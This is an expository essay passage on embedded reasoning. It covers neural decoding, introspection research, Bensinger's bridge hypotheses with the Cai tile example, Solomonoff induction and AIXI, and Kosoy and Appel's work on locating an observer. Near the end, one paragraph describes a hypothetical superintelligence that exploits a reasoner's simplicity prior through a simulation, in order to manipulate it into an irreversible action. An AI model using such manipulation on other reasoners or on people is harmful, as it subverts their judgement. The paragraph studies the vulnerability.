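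Decoders can transfer in this way because imagining reuses some of the activity involved in seeing. Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, an area that helps people recognise objects, in 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, according to the Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026). The patients looked at hundreds of pictures, then later closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects. Wadia told Michigan Public in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that about 40% of the neurons that had responded to an object became active again, about as strongly, when the patient imagined it.

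Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, went further and turned brain activity into sentences. Six people spent about 17 hours each watching or recalling short videos in an fMRI scanner. The method has three stages:

1. Online workers wrote 20 captions for each of 2,180 videos, and a language model converted the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. For each participant, Horikawa fitted a linear model that predicts these numbers from brain activity, leaving out 72 videos for testing.
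3. For each test video, the linear model converted the participant's brain activity into numbers. A search then began with a meaningless placeholder. In each of 100 rounds, a second language model suggested changes to the words, and the search kept the versions whose numbers came closest to those from the brain.

Horikawa tested whether each description fitted the right video better than 99 other videos, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The descriptions identified about 50% of the videos that people watched. For videos that people recalled with their eyes closed, accuracy reached nearly 40% in the best participants. These figures use brain activity averaged over five viewings or five recollections of each video.

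The descriptions also contained some information about who did what to whom. They matched the videos less well when Horikawa shuffled their words, for example by changing "a bird eats a snake" to "a snake eats a bird". But most of the videos showed ordinary scenes, and Horikawa can't rule out a bias towards what usually happens. If the brain activity indicated only a man, a dog and a bite, a decoder trained on ordinary captions might still write that the dog bit the man.

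Imagined pictures are generally harder to decode than seen ones. Zhang and colleagues compared published accuracy scores for five decoders that reconstruct pictures, all from tests in which people choose between two options. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. One decoder's accuracy fell from about 91% to 65% for complex scenes, and from about 76% to 50%, the level of guessing, for simple shapes. The results come from separate reports, so this is not a controlled comparison.

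### What decoding leaves out

Successful decoding shows that neural activity contains information about what someone is seeing or imagining, but not that the brain uses this information. The desk lamp's light shows whether the number of presses is odd, but it has no effect on the switch, which would still alternate between on and off if the bulb burned out. Decoding also doesn't show how a system produced the information. A decoder could read the answer 12 from either the device that multiplies by repeated addition or the one that looks up products in a table.

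To learn which activity a computation depends on, researchers have to change the activity and observe the effects. Horikawa left the brain's language areas out of the analysis and still identified almost 50% of the watched videos. This suggests that other areas contain enough information for the decoder to identify many of the videos. But the participants' language areas were still working, so the result doesn't show that they could have understood the videos without those areas.

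Part of a decoder's output also comes from the decoder itself. All six of Horikawa's participants were native Japanese speakers, and one knew little English, but the descriptions were in English because the training captions were. When Horikawa trained the linear model on captions with shuffled words, the descriptions were jumbled. He takes this as evidence that the second language model doesn't impose sentence structure by itself, but it also shows how much the output depends on the training captions. Horikawa therefore calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of what is in the mind.

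Decoders that produce pictures can add even more content that isn't in the brain data. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers obtained convincing pictures from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and selecting some afterwards. They recommend checking how much a decoder's score depends on the real brain data. Testing an interpretability method on a network with random weights is a similar precaution.

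People with aphantasia can't form mental images at will. Zhang and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues nevertheless decoded what such people were trying to imagine from activity in their primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. This activity was unlike the activity for seeing, since a decoder trained on one and tested on the other was right only 26.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 43.9% for people with ordinary imagery. Someone who relied on the decoder alone might conclude that people with aphantasia have mental images. The main reason to think they don't is their own reports, so it matters how far we can trust those reports.

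### When people are right about their own minds

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements. On their view, we explain our actions by naming a plausible cause, and the explanation is correct if that cause happens to be the real one.

In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

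Nisbett and Wilson also review earlier experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people agreed to a second series of electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for continuing had weaker bodily reactions to the shocks and learned faster than those given a good reason, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. In another, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions then moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. The essay experiment is better evidence that people can miss a change in their own minds, although they may have misremembered their earlier opinion. In the shock experiment, the pain ratings may have been too crude to reveal a difference.

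Choice blindness is a more striking failure. In these experiments, people pick the more attractive of two faces, then look at the picture they chose and explain why. On some trials the experimenter secretly shows them the other face instead. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes how people justify a choice they never made, and notes that the effect extends to economic, political and moral choices. If a man picks a woman without earrings, receives a picture of a woman with earrings, and says he liked the earrings, that can't have been his reason. But the trick gives people a false belief about what they chose, so it doesn't show that they are usually wrong about their reasons for choices they really made.

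*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that studies like the one with the stockings confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared how the stockings felt and preferred the last pair, without knowing that its position made it feel better. This defence is reasonable, but it works partly by narrowing what we expect introspection to tell us.

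Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction. As *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, they accepted that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to. They doubted reports of *why* people think or act as they do.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges even those doubts. Participants made 100 choices between hypothetical homes or between real films. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and Morris and colleagues compared their answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average participant's correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films (1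 would be a perfect match). Excluding the many participants who had used only one feature, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about the rule they had used to combine the features, but still better than chance.

The features were in plain view and were plausible reasons, which are the conditions in which Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right. Participants might also have worked out their weights by watching what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers knew something about themselves that their choices didn't show. But they may not have observed the process of choosing. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can say that it mattered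 without having noticed its effect on any particular choice.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt avoids questions about causes. In his method, experience sampling, people carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe that moment without explaining it or generalising from it. Some people who believe they think mostly in words find few words in their samples. Hurlburt concludes that people can describe single moments well even if they are wrong about what their experience is usually like. Sceptics reply that researchers can seldom check these descriptions independently.

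Reports about the recent past can also include some guesswork. *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* found that feedback on how well people had done at a task influenced whether they said their minds had been wandering, so they apparently inferred their state partly from their performance. But reports of mind wandering also correlate with differences in brain activity, eye movements and pupil size, so people are not just guessing.

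People may be able to notice some of the processes they fail to report. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, compares these processes to the gorilla in a famous experiment, which many viewers miss because they are attending to something else. He suggests that people could learn to notice more by directing their attention inwards, as some therapists already ask them to, but he admits that the evidence is mostly indirect. He also expects attention to reveal only the larger steps of a process. Someone estimating how common murder is might notice that examples come to mind easily, but probably not how their memory finds them.

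### Reports that leave the hardware open

Even an accurate report of an experience doesn't describe a brain. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, like Feigl, held that sensations are brain processes, so he had to explain how people who know nothing about brains can report these processes. His 1959 paper *Sensations and Brain Processes* discusses someone who reports an after-image that is yellowish at the edge and orange towards the centre. On his account, the person is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when they are awake, have their eyes open and see an orange in good light.

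Smart calls such reports topic-neutral. Closer To Truth's *Smart's Topic-Neutral Identity* explains that phrases such as "something is going on" don't commit the speaker to a physical or a non-physical process. Similarly, "somebody rang the doorbell" leaves open who it was. The person with the after-image may therefore still be talking about a brain process.

Smart insists that this is a claim of identity, not correlation. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself. Brain recordings can't show whether the experience of an after-image is neural activity or only accompanies it, because the activity would match people's reports equally well in either case.

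One objection to Smart is that a person making the report doesn't say in what respect the two occasions are alike. He replies that people can notice a likeness without being able to say what it consists in. Another objection is that his account leaves out what the after-image is like for the person who has it. If oranges had always looked to someone the way limes look to everyone else, that person could truthfully make the same report. Critics conclude that Smart has described only the circumstances in which people have the experience.

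That objection counts more against Smart's translation than against his point about neutrality. Someone who thinks that after-images are not physical can agree that a person who says "I see an orange patch" is making no claim about neurons. If mental states are multiply realisable, the same words could be true of a creature without neurons.

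## Bridge hypotheses: connecting experience to hardware

People who report after-images make no claim about neurons, but people eventually learned that they see with their brains. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Later investigators opened the heads of people who looked like them, examined the brain under a microscope and found a fine mesh of connected cells. They then had to infer that a similar organ in their own heads was doing their thinking. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* is about what an artificial reasoner would need to make the same inference. Rob Bensinger wrote the essay in December 2013, based on a Facebook discussion of the problem started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of safe AI.

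A bridge rule pairs items in a reasoner's data with items in its model of the world. A bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the reasoner holds with some probability and can revise. The essay calls these hypotheses "phenomenological" because they concern the reasoner's experiences as it introspects them.

### Cai's colours

The essay's example is Cai, an imaginary reasoner that has to predict the next group of colours in this sequence:

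CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

The letters stand for cyan, yellow and magenta. Saying that Cai believes something means only that it makes predictions as a believer would, so Cai need not be conscious.

Cai starts out believing that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change by fixed laws. A tile's next state depends only on its own present state and the states of the tiles that share an edge with it. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, black or grey. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, so only the tiles to its south, west, north and east can affect its senses. It guesses that the four colours in each group come from those four tiles, in that order. It can't sense the corner tiles directly and can only infer their states.

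Hypothesis A has a simple bridge: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Its physical laws are more complicated.

- Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, except that it stays black if it also touches a third white tile.

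In Hypothesis B, the only physical law is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. Its bridge has the same three pairings, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as though it were black.

The essay gives the present state of the grid under each hypothesis, and we can use the laws to work out the earlier states and the next one. In the table, w, g and b stand for white, grey and black. The table omits Cai and the bottom row because they stay black throughout. All the exchanges in a step happen at once.

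| Group | Colours Cai sees | A: top row | A: west, east | B: top row | B: west, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w | w, g | w w w | w, g |
| 2 | CYYY | w w g | w, w | w w g | w, w |
| 3 | CYCM | w b w | w, g | w g w | w, g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w g | w, w | g w g | w, w |
| 5 | not yet seen | w b w | w, g | w g w | g, g |

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. They first differ in how they explain the cyan patch to the north in group 3. Under A the northern tile has turned black, while under B it is grey and only looks black. A grey tile there exchanges shades with both upper corners, so under B the upper left corner is grey by group 4, though Cai can't see it. In the next step that corner turns the western tile grey. A therefore predicts CYCM for group 5, and B predicts CMCM. If the western patch is yellow, B is wrong, and if it is magenta, A is wrong.

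People face similar choices. Someone who sees a dark spot on a wall can suppose that the wall has a spot or that their glasses have a speck on them. Supposing a speck makes their account of the wall simpler but their account of how they see more complicated.

Before group 5 arrives, the evidence can't help Cai choose. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after an observation *O* is

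P(*H* | *O*) = P(*O* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*O*).

A and B both give probability 1 to the sixteen colours so far, so the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed since the start. That ratio depends on how Cai weighs simplicity. Solomonoff induction, the best-known formal ideal of prediction, favours hypotheses that a short program can express, but Cai would still need a way to compare an extra law of physics with an extra exception in a bridge. The essay argues that such trade-offs occur and affect what a reasoner should expect, but leaves open which hypothesis Cai should prefer.

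### Why "cyan" tiles don't help

Bayes' rule also shows why Cai needs a bridge. To use the rule, Cai must know how probable the observation "yellow in the west" would be if a hypothesis were true. A hypothesis that describes only white, black and grey tiles gives no probability for yellow. This is the type error. The data and the hypothesis are in different formats, so Cai can't tell whether they match until a bridge rule connects them.

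*Building Phenomenological Bridges* argues that Cai would face the same problem even if it chose different words for its tiles. If it called them cyan, yellow and magenta instead of black, white and grey, it would still have to compare the colours it perceives with hypothetical colours that it doesn't perceive. Separate words make this distinction easier to remember but don't create it.

In the new vocabulary, Hypothesis B's exception becomes "a magenta tile to the north looks cyan". That would be a contradiction if "magenta" and "cyan" both named how things look. It makes sense only because "magenta" here names a state of a tile, which takes part in exchanges with other tiles, and "cyan" names something in Cai's data. Even the rule "cyan tiles look cyan" could be false. The upper left corner can also be a magenta tile without looking like anything to Cai, who never sees it.

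### From colours to voltages

Cai's bridges connect its experiences to its surroundings. It also needs a bridge to its own hardware, but it can't build one while it pictures itself as one black tile, because a single tile with three possible states is too simple to carry out its reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, as if someone had plugged Cai into a simulated world, or the grid is much more complicated than Cai thinks.

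Suppose an AI knows more about itself and has learned to break its red and green visual field down into 1s and 0s. It sees through a microscope that each transistor is at a high or a low voltage. The two descriptions now have almost the same structure, but the AI still has to find out whether a high voltage is its introspected 1 or 0, just as the mind with the toggle had to find the voltage of its green. An engineer can call either voltage 1, but the AI's 1s and 0s are already part of its data, so it can be wrong about which voltage goes with each.

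The AI could test the claim with a meter, as the mind with the toggle could. If every transistor follows the same convention, one reliable reading is enough to predict all the others. If each of a million transistors might follow its own convention, there are 2^1,000,000 possible bridges, and the AI would need a million readings to find the right one. Engineers build circuits in which a low voltage means 1 on some wires, so the AI could discover an exception like the one in hypothesis B.

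The test also relies on another bridge hypothesis, about how meters and microscopes affect what the AI sees. The AI learns the voltage by looking at a meter, which gives it more visual data, so it must already trust this hypothesis to conclude anything about the transistor. People who studied neurons were in the same position, since they had to look at them with their own eyes.

A successful test would show that the voltage and the experience go together, but not why. According to the essay, a bridge hypothesis may claim that a physical state causes an experience, that the experience is the physical state, or only that the two are correlated. As with Smart's after-images, we can't tell from the readings which claim is right. Whichever is right, the AI can use the correlation to predict what it will experience if someone changes the voltage. A bridge hypothesis can also go from experience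 to the physical world, as when a reasoner links its experience of deciding to press a button with the movement of its arm.

An agent can connect its experience to its hardware without a complete model of itself. Bensinger compares a complete self-model to a map that contains a perfect copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. One reader objected that a program can contain its own full source code, as programs called quines do. Others replied that source code leaves out the contents of memory and the voltages in the machine. Someone who wants to know why a neural network failed at a task usually has to examine the trained network, not just the code that trained it. An AI could build an exact replica of itself outside its own memory, but it would then have to study the replica like any other object.

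In comments on the follow-up essay, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger adds that a complete bridge would also cover physical states that involve no experience, such as death. A reasoner can revise this part as it learns more about death, but it can't test the revision by dying. Bensinger also allows bridges to other minds and to unconscious states. A brain decoder resembles a bridge to someone else's mind.

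### A sense of memory use

A bridge can connect the world to introspective data as well as to data from eyes or cameras. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a hypothetical AI that can sense how much of its working memory it is using. The amount it senses is evidence about the universe, because the universe must contain a copy of the AI with at least that much memory.

Suppose the AI thinks its machine is equally likely to have 8 or 64 gigabytes of memory, and it senses that 20 are in use. If the sense is always accurate, the machine must have 64. If the sense is faulty, and would give so high a reading 1% of the time on the smaller machine and 50% of the time on the larger one, the larger machine is now 50 times as likely as the smaller. So introspection can be useful evidence even when it is fallible, as long as it correlates with the facts and the reasoner has some idea how strongly.

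People can do this too. The essay suggests that someone who longs to have children could infer, from the longing alone, that they might be an evolved creature in a universe where minds evolve. The inference is weak, because a designer could also have given them the longing. People generally learn more from looking outwards, but Bensinger points out that an artificial reasoner might have different strengths, because engineers could give it reliable internal monitors that people lack.

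### How bridges go wrong

If a reasoner puts no limit on how complicated its bridges can be, it can believe almost anything about the world. In the essay's example, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, except that the arbitrary mapping is now part of the reasoner's own theory.

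Under the apricot theory, the bridge would need an entry for each of the sixteen colours Cai has seen so far. Picking one of three colours takes about 1.6 bits, so the entries come to about 25 bits, and each new group of four colours adds about six more. Hypothesis A needs no additions as long as its predictions succeed. The apricot theory also makes no predictions, because all 81 possible colour groups are equally likely under it until Cai has seen the next one and written it into the bridge.

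One reader applied the same reasoning to a rock. Suppose a program believes, through some elaborate encoding, that it is running on a certain rock. Its bridge hypothesis will soon fail to predict its next experience, and if it learns from evidence as we do, it will move towards another hypothesis, such as that it is running on a robot. The reader therefore proposed that a physical system embodies a reasoner only if the reasoner would eventually conclude, by ordinary induction, that it is running on that system. This is an attractive way to use the inside question to answer the outside one, but it applies only to computations that form hypotheses about themselves, which excludes lamps and adders. It also assumes that the reasoner prefers simple bridge hypotheses. The reader admits that a reasoner with stranger inductive habits could keep complicating its hypothesis and continue to believe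 it is running on the rock.

Too strong a preference for simple bridges causes the opposite problem. Under the simplest bridge, something exists if and only if one experiences it. Cai's world would then consist of four coloured patches, with no corners and no Cai in the middle. If hypothesis B is true, the same patches, CYYY, lead to CYCM after group 2 and to CMCM after group 4, because a corner tile has changed out of sight. Without corners, Cai would have to explain the difference by adding laws about what it saw several steps earlier.

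Bensinger argues against trying to avoid both problems by giving the AI a bridge axiom, a bridge rule that it treats as certain. The designers themselves aren't certain about the final laws of physics or about how the AI's perceptions arise from them. Making the AI certain doesn't give it better grounds for its belief, and a false rule would still lead it into mistakes. The AI's hardware can also change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning in agents that are part of their environment, lists as one obstacle that such agents are made of parts that can be modified.

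Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that high voltage corresponds to its introspected 1, and engineers replace its chip with one where low voltage does. If each new meter reading is 100 times as likely under the reversed rule as under the old one, two readings multiply the odds by 10,000, and the AI now thinks the reversed rule is about ten times as likely as the old one. If the AI instead held the old rule as an axiom, the reversed rule would start at probability zero, and Bayes' rule would keep it there no matter how many readings came in. The AI would have to decide that its meters were broken or that the laws of electricity had changed.

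### Can a reasoner do without them?

Bensinger himself calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*. They require a permanent line between two kinds of hypothesis, and designers may penalise complexity too heavily on one side of it. A scheme that suits one kind of brain may also fail if someone moves or extends that brain's visual areas onto new hardware and its experiences change radically. The division between sensations and the physical world also sounds like dualism. If the world is purely physical, a reasoner that understood it completely would seem not to need a separate vocabulary for its own experiences.

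His answer is "yes and no". A reasoner may stop believing that sensations and the world are fundamentally different, as many people have, and still find it useful to represent them differently. To learn from evidence, it needs both perceptions and beliefs that those perceptions can change. Without expectations, Cai would see colours but never consider what they predict. Without perceptions, it would have only a fixed stock of world-models. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and never use them. In Bensinger's view, the unity of physics is no more a reason for a mind to use a single format than having only one Earth is a reason to walk on one leg.

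A reader of the first essay argued that Cai could write hypothesis A or B as a single computer program that predicts the next colours. The hypothesis would then be the behaviour of the whole program, and splitting it into physics and a bridge would be a convenience. This is right if Cai only wants to predict colours. But a program that computes tiles and then colours still contains a step from one to the other, whether or not Cai calls it a bridge. If Cai gets a new sensor, only that step has to change. If the program had no such step, Cai would have to relearn all of it for the new sensor, and couldn't use it to infer anything about the corners.

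A bridge hypothesis connects two ways of representing things, and the same thing can feature in both. In an AI made of gears and pulleys, a gear can be represented as a piece of metal in the AI's model of the world and as part of whatever produces its experience of blue. The AI can learn that jamming a certain gear makes the blue disappear even if it is unsure exactly where its own boundaries are. Another reader worried that talk of bridges draws a sharp line between a mind's inner processing and everything else, since it is hard to say which gears are inside the line. That objection would be serious if a bridge had to join two regions of space.

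Learners might also form bridge hypotheses without designers building them in. In a comment on *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger 2014), the next essay in the series, a reader called V_V argued that any sufficiently intelligent learner will include itself in its model of the world if that improves its predictions. V_V's example was that people start out as intuitive dualists, and many change their minds after seeing what drugs and injuries do to thought. Bensinger was not confident that designers could rely on this, partly because a reasoner has to know much more about its physical condition than what would kill it. V_V's example is reassuring about learners that can already form the relevant hypotheses, because people could already ask whether their thoughts depended on their brains, and those who concluded that they did had adopted a bridge hypothesis.

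Comments on the follow-up essay describe two extremes, an agent that knows only about its perceptions and one that knows only about the world and treats each perception as a change in its world model. Even the second agent, which sounds like the physicalist's ideal, needs a rule that determines which part of its model changes, and how, when it sees yellow. If the rule is fixed in advance, it is a bridge axiom, with the risks just described; if the agent can revise it, it is a bridge hypothesis.

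Updateless decision theory was the only serious candidate Bensinger knew of for avoiding bridges. In it, an agent chooses a policy for every input it might receive instead of revising hypotheses. According to a comment on the first essay, such an agent knows its own program as a piece of mathematics and tries to prove what the world would be like if the program followed a given policy. During a proof, it may find that some transistors behave as the program does, and it needs no separate hypothesis that they are its hardware. The commenter acknowledges a large drawback, which is that designers would have to state the agent's goals in terms of the most basic level of reality. We know what paperclips look like but not how to describe them at that level. The agent must also recognise which events in the world count as its program's inputs and outputs, so its proof still has to settle the outside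 question of which computation a physical system performs.

*Naturalized induction*, an essay on decision theory by Caspar Oesterheld, shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Imagine two equally likely worlds, each with one agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button gains 1 unit of value in the first world and loses 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second might also be you, pressing has an expected value of −24.5, so you shouldn't press. If that agent can't be you, your experiences rule out the second world, so pressing gains 1 unit.

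Oesterheld suspects that there is no fact about whether the second agent is you, because he sees no way to test whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. The AI with the meter can test this, but only for hardware it can reach and only once it can compare a reading with what it introspects. It can't test an agent in a world that may not exist. Oesterheld therefore considers an agent that pretends to be a fictional, non-physical copy of itself, present in every possible world, and acts based on how its choices correlate with events in those worlds. This agent never has to decide which physical systems are instances of it. But it refuses to press the button when the second world obviously contains no agent like it, because it can't treat its own existence as evidence about which world is real.

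## Formal models of a reasoner that is part of the world it predicts

Solomonoff induction would give Cai, the reasoner with the coloured tiles, an exact way to weigh hypotheses. Its data are a string of 0s and 1s, and its hypotheses are all the programs that print such strings on a chosen computer. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a new digit arrives, the reasoner drops every program that printed a different digit in that position.

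Write M(*x*) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*.

After *x*, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(*x*1) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)). Suppose only two programs fit the data 010101. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and a 13-bit program alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9.

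No real computer could carry out Solomonoff induction, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever print another digit. It is interesting as an ideal because it needs little data. If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, the reasoner makes only about 1,000 bits' worth of mistakes before it predicts about as well as that program. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, adds actions. The programs it considers take its actions as input and print observations and rewards, and it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

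### A reasoner outside its world

In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger pictures this arrangement as two machines, Alice, who is the reasoner, and Everett, who is everything else. Each has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape, and each one's output is the other's input. Alice might start with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last digit or reverses it. If she writes 1 and receives 1, only "always writes 1" and "copies her last digit" remain, each with a probability of 50%. Solomonoff induction extends her list of hypotheses to every program.

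Every hypothesis on Alice's list concerns only what Everett will write next. None concerns her working tape, because Everett can't reach it. A real machine's surroundings can wipe its memory or crush it. Bensinger gives the example of a volcano, which would harm an agent physically, not by sending it unhelpful data. He calls reasoners like Alice Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body can exist apart. Alice's only link between the physical world and her experience is a bridge axiom, which states that Everett's 0 is her 0 and his 1 is her 1. She can't revise this axiom, so she may expect to go on seeing colours after an anvil has flattened her, and she can't consider that a change to her circuits might make her smell her surroundings instead of seeing them.

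Specialists in AIXI have answered this objection. One, replying anonymously, sees no real difference between the end of all observations and an endless run of identical ones. After an anvil falls, some of AIXI's programs output "black" forever with the lowest possible reward, so AIXI could learn to avoid anvils. It might drop one on itself first, but so might any learner, including a person. The specialist treats damage the same way. If choosing to raise the left arm starts to raise the right arm at step 718, AIXI's list includes a program that swaps the arms at that step. V_V, commenting on Bensinger's essay, adds that AIXI can't model changes to itself because it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable, but that computable versions of it could represent themselves as part of their environment.

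These replies show that AIXI can represent swapped arms and blank screens, but they deal less well with damage to its reasoning. AIXI plans on the assumption that it will keep choosing by the same method, with its memory intact, so it could represent a pill that erased its memory only as a change that made the world stop responding to its chosen actions. Its past data also contain little evidence that such damage is coming. A program that matches all the data so far and then outputs only black needs extra code for the change, and no earlier data favour it over a program that continues as before.

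People have no experience of their own deaths either, but they have seen what heavy objects do to others. A program that simulates physics could support the same inference, since it would simulate the camera being crushed. It would then keep reading digits from the place where the camera used to be. Whether it reads the debris as black, as noise or as a large reward depends on details of the code that reads the digits, and those details have not been tested against any past data.

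### What it costs to locate an observer

A program that predicts sense data by simulating the world also needs instructions for finding the camera in the simulation and turning the camera's physical states into digits. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) think these instructions probably take more bits than the laws of physics do.

Suppose the world is a cellular automaton of 1,024 by 1,024 cells that runs for 4,096 steps, and a robot in it has a camera that delivers one digit per step. Picking one of 1,024 rows takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. The figures for the laws, the starting state and the decoding rule are invented.

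| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| laws of the automaton | 60 |
| starting state | 200 |
| row and column of the camera | 20 |
| step at which the data begin | 12 |
| rule for turning the camera's cells into digits | 80 |
| total | 372 |

The physics program uses 260 bits to specify the world and another 112 to specify the observer. A program that copies out the data is about as long as the data, so it has more weight than the physics program for about the first 372 digits. If specifying the observer took no bits, the physics program would have more weight after about 260 digits.

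A delay of 112 digits hardly matters to a reasoner with a camera, but Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can need far more than one digit per bit. For example, the number of attempts needed to guess a password by trial and error grows exponentially with the password's length. A learner that had to try 112-bit descriptions of the observer one at a time could need about 5 × 10³³ attempts. Kosoy and Appel also find it suspicious that a clump of dust in outer space would take about as many bits to locate and decode as a robot. Before it has any data, the reasoner therefore considers itself about as likely to be dust as to be a robot.

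The code for finding and decoding the camera also distorts predictions. Kosoy and Appel imagine someone throwing a towel over the camera. An exception such as "if every pixel is black, the laws of physics change" is short when written in terms of the data, because the program already contains the code that finds and decodes the camera. If the exception takes 20 bits, the program with it has about a millionth of the weight of the program without it. Earlier data can't widen that gap, because the two programs make the same predictions until the towel lands. Writing the same exception into the laws of the automaton would take 132 bits, because we would have to describe the camera there as well, and the weight would fall by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁹. A physicist would say that the second figure is more accurate, because nothing in physics makes this camera special.

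Someone could also exploit the reasoner's preference for short descriptions. In another example from Kosoy and Appel, a superintelligence in a hypothetical universe simulates the reasoner's surroundings and delivers the data through an easily described channel. If this shortened the description of the observer from 112 bits to 12, and the rest of the program were no longer than before, the reasoner would think it 2^100 times as likely that it was inside the simulation as outside it. The superintelligence could then make the simulation depart from reality at a moment chosen to get the reasoner to do something irreversible.

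### Does the cost count against computationalism?

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), a LessWrong essay, presents an argument that computationalists should find their own view improbable for this reason. Its author attributes a similar argument to a talk by a writer known as cube_flipper, and finds the conclusion hard to accept. The rival view is that experience is some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. The essay calls this view physicalism, but Kosoy and Appel use that word for a computationalist theory, so "the field view" is a clearer name.

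The argument divides a reasoner's model into a theory of physics, a bridge that gives the experience present in any region of space and time, and a pointer to the reasoner's own region. A field bridge only has to specify patterns in a field. A computationalist bridge has to specify how to find a program in the physics, which may require interpreting voltages as logic gates, gates as machine code, and machine code as a program in some higher language. Each layer of interpretation makes the bridge longer. If the field bridge took 300 bits and the computationalist bridge 500, the field view would start 2^200 times as probable. Our experience would never reduce this advantage, because the argument assumes that both views fit it equally well. The argument also assumes that we should adopt the best model's bridge as our theory of consciousness.

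Computationalists can reply that the bridge doesn't have to list the layers if a short, general definition of implementation covers them all. The essay conjectures that such a definition exists but doesn't provide one, and grants that it might be uncomputable, in which case no program could contain it. A short definition would also have to be strict to avoid the extra bits. The simple mapping account fits on one line, but under it a rock performs nearly every computation. A bridge built on it would be short, but the pointer would then need more bits to specify which of the countless computations in a region is the reasoner's.

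The field bridge may not be short either. It has to turn patterns in a field into the experience of seeing red or having a toothache, and nobody has written down the rule. One reader objected that if someone kept moving to new kinds of hardware while running the same program, the field view would need a new rule for each kind, while the computationalist would need only one. The author answered that a supporter of the field view would expect the person's experience to change with the hardware, or would say the person was deluded in finding it unchanged.

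This exchange shows a problem with using Solomonoff induction to choose between theories, since it compares them only by the digits they predict. If the new hardware runs the same program, the reasoner's memory holds the same digits as before. A version of the field view that predicted different digits would therefore be wrong, and if it predicted the same digits but a different experience, that difference would not count in its favor.

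The assumption that the best bridge is also the true theory of consciousness seems the weakest part of the argument. For the mind that sees green and blue, the shortest reading code might print 1 whenever the mind's toggle is above 0.7 volts. This code would predict the mind's data well, but it wouldn't show that voltage, rather than the computation the voltage takes part in, makes the difference between green and blue. A comment on *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* goes further and argues that if experience follows necessarily from physics, the bridge shouldn't count towards the program's length. That is plausible for a theory of what exists, but a program that has to print one observer's data still needs code to select them, even if everything it prints follows from the physics.

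The argument therefore gives much more reason to demand a short definition of implementation from computationalists than to accept the field view. They need one if they want to judge theories by their length.

### Physics and mathematics in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel's theory contains such a definition. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy told Filan that a hypothesis should describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, and that the agent should then look for its own source code in that universe. If the code is running there on certain inputs, the agent should expect to see those inputs. The agent therefore has to know which programs a universe runs, which is the outside question.

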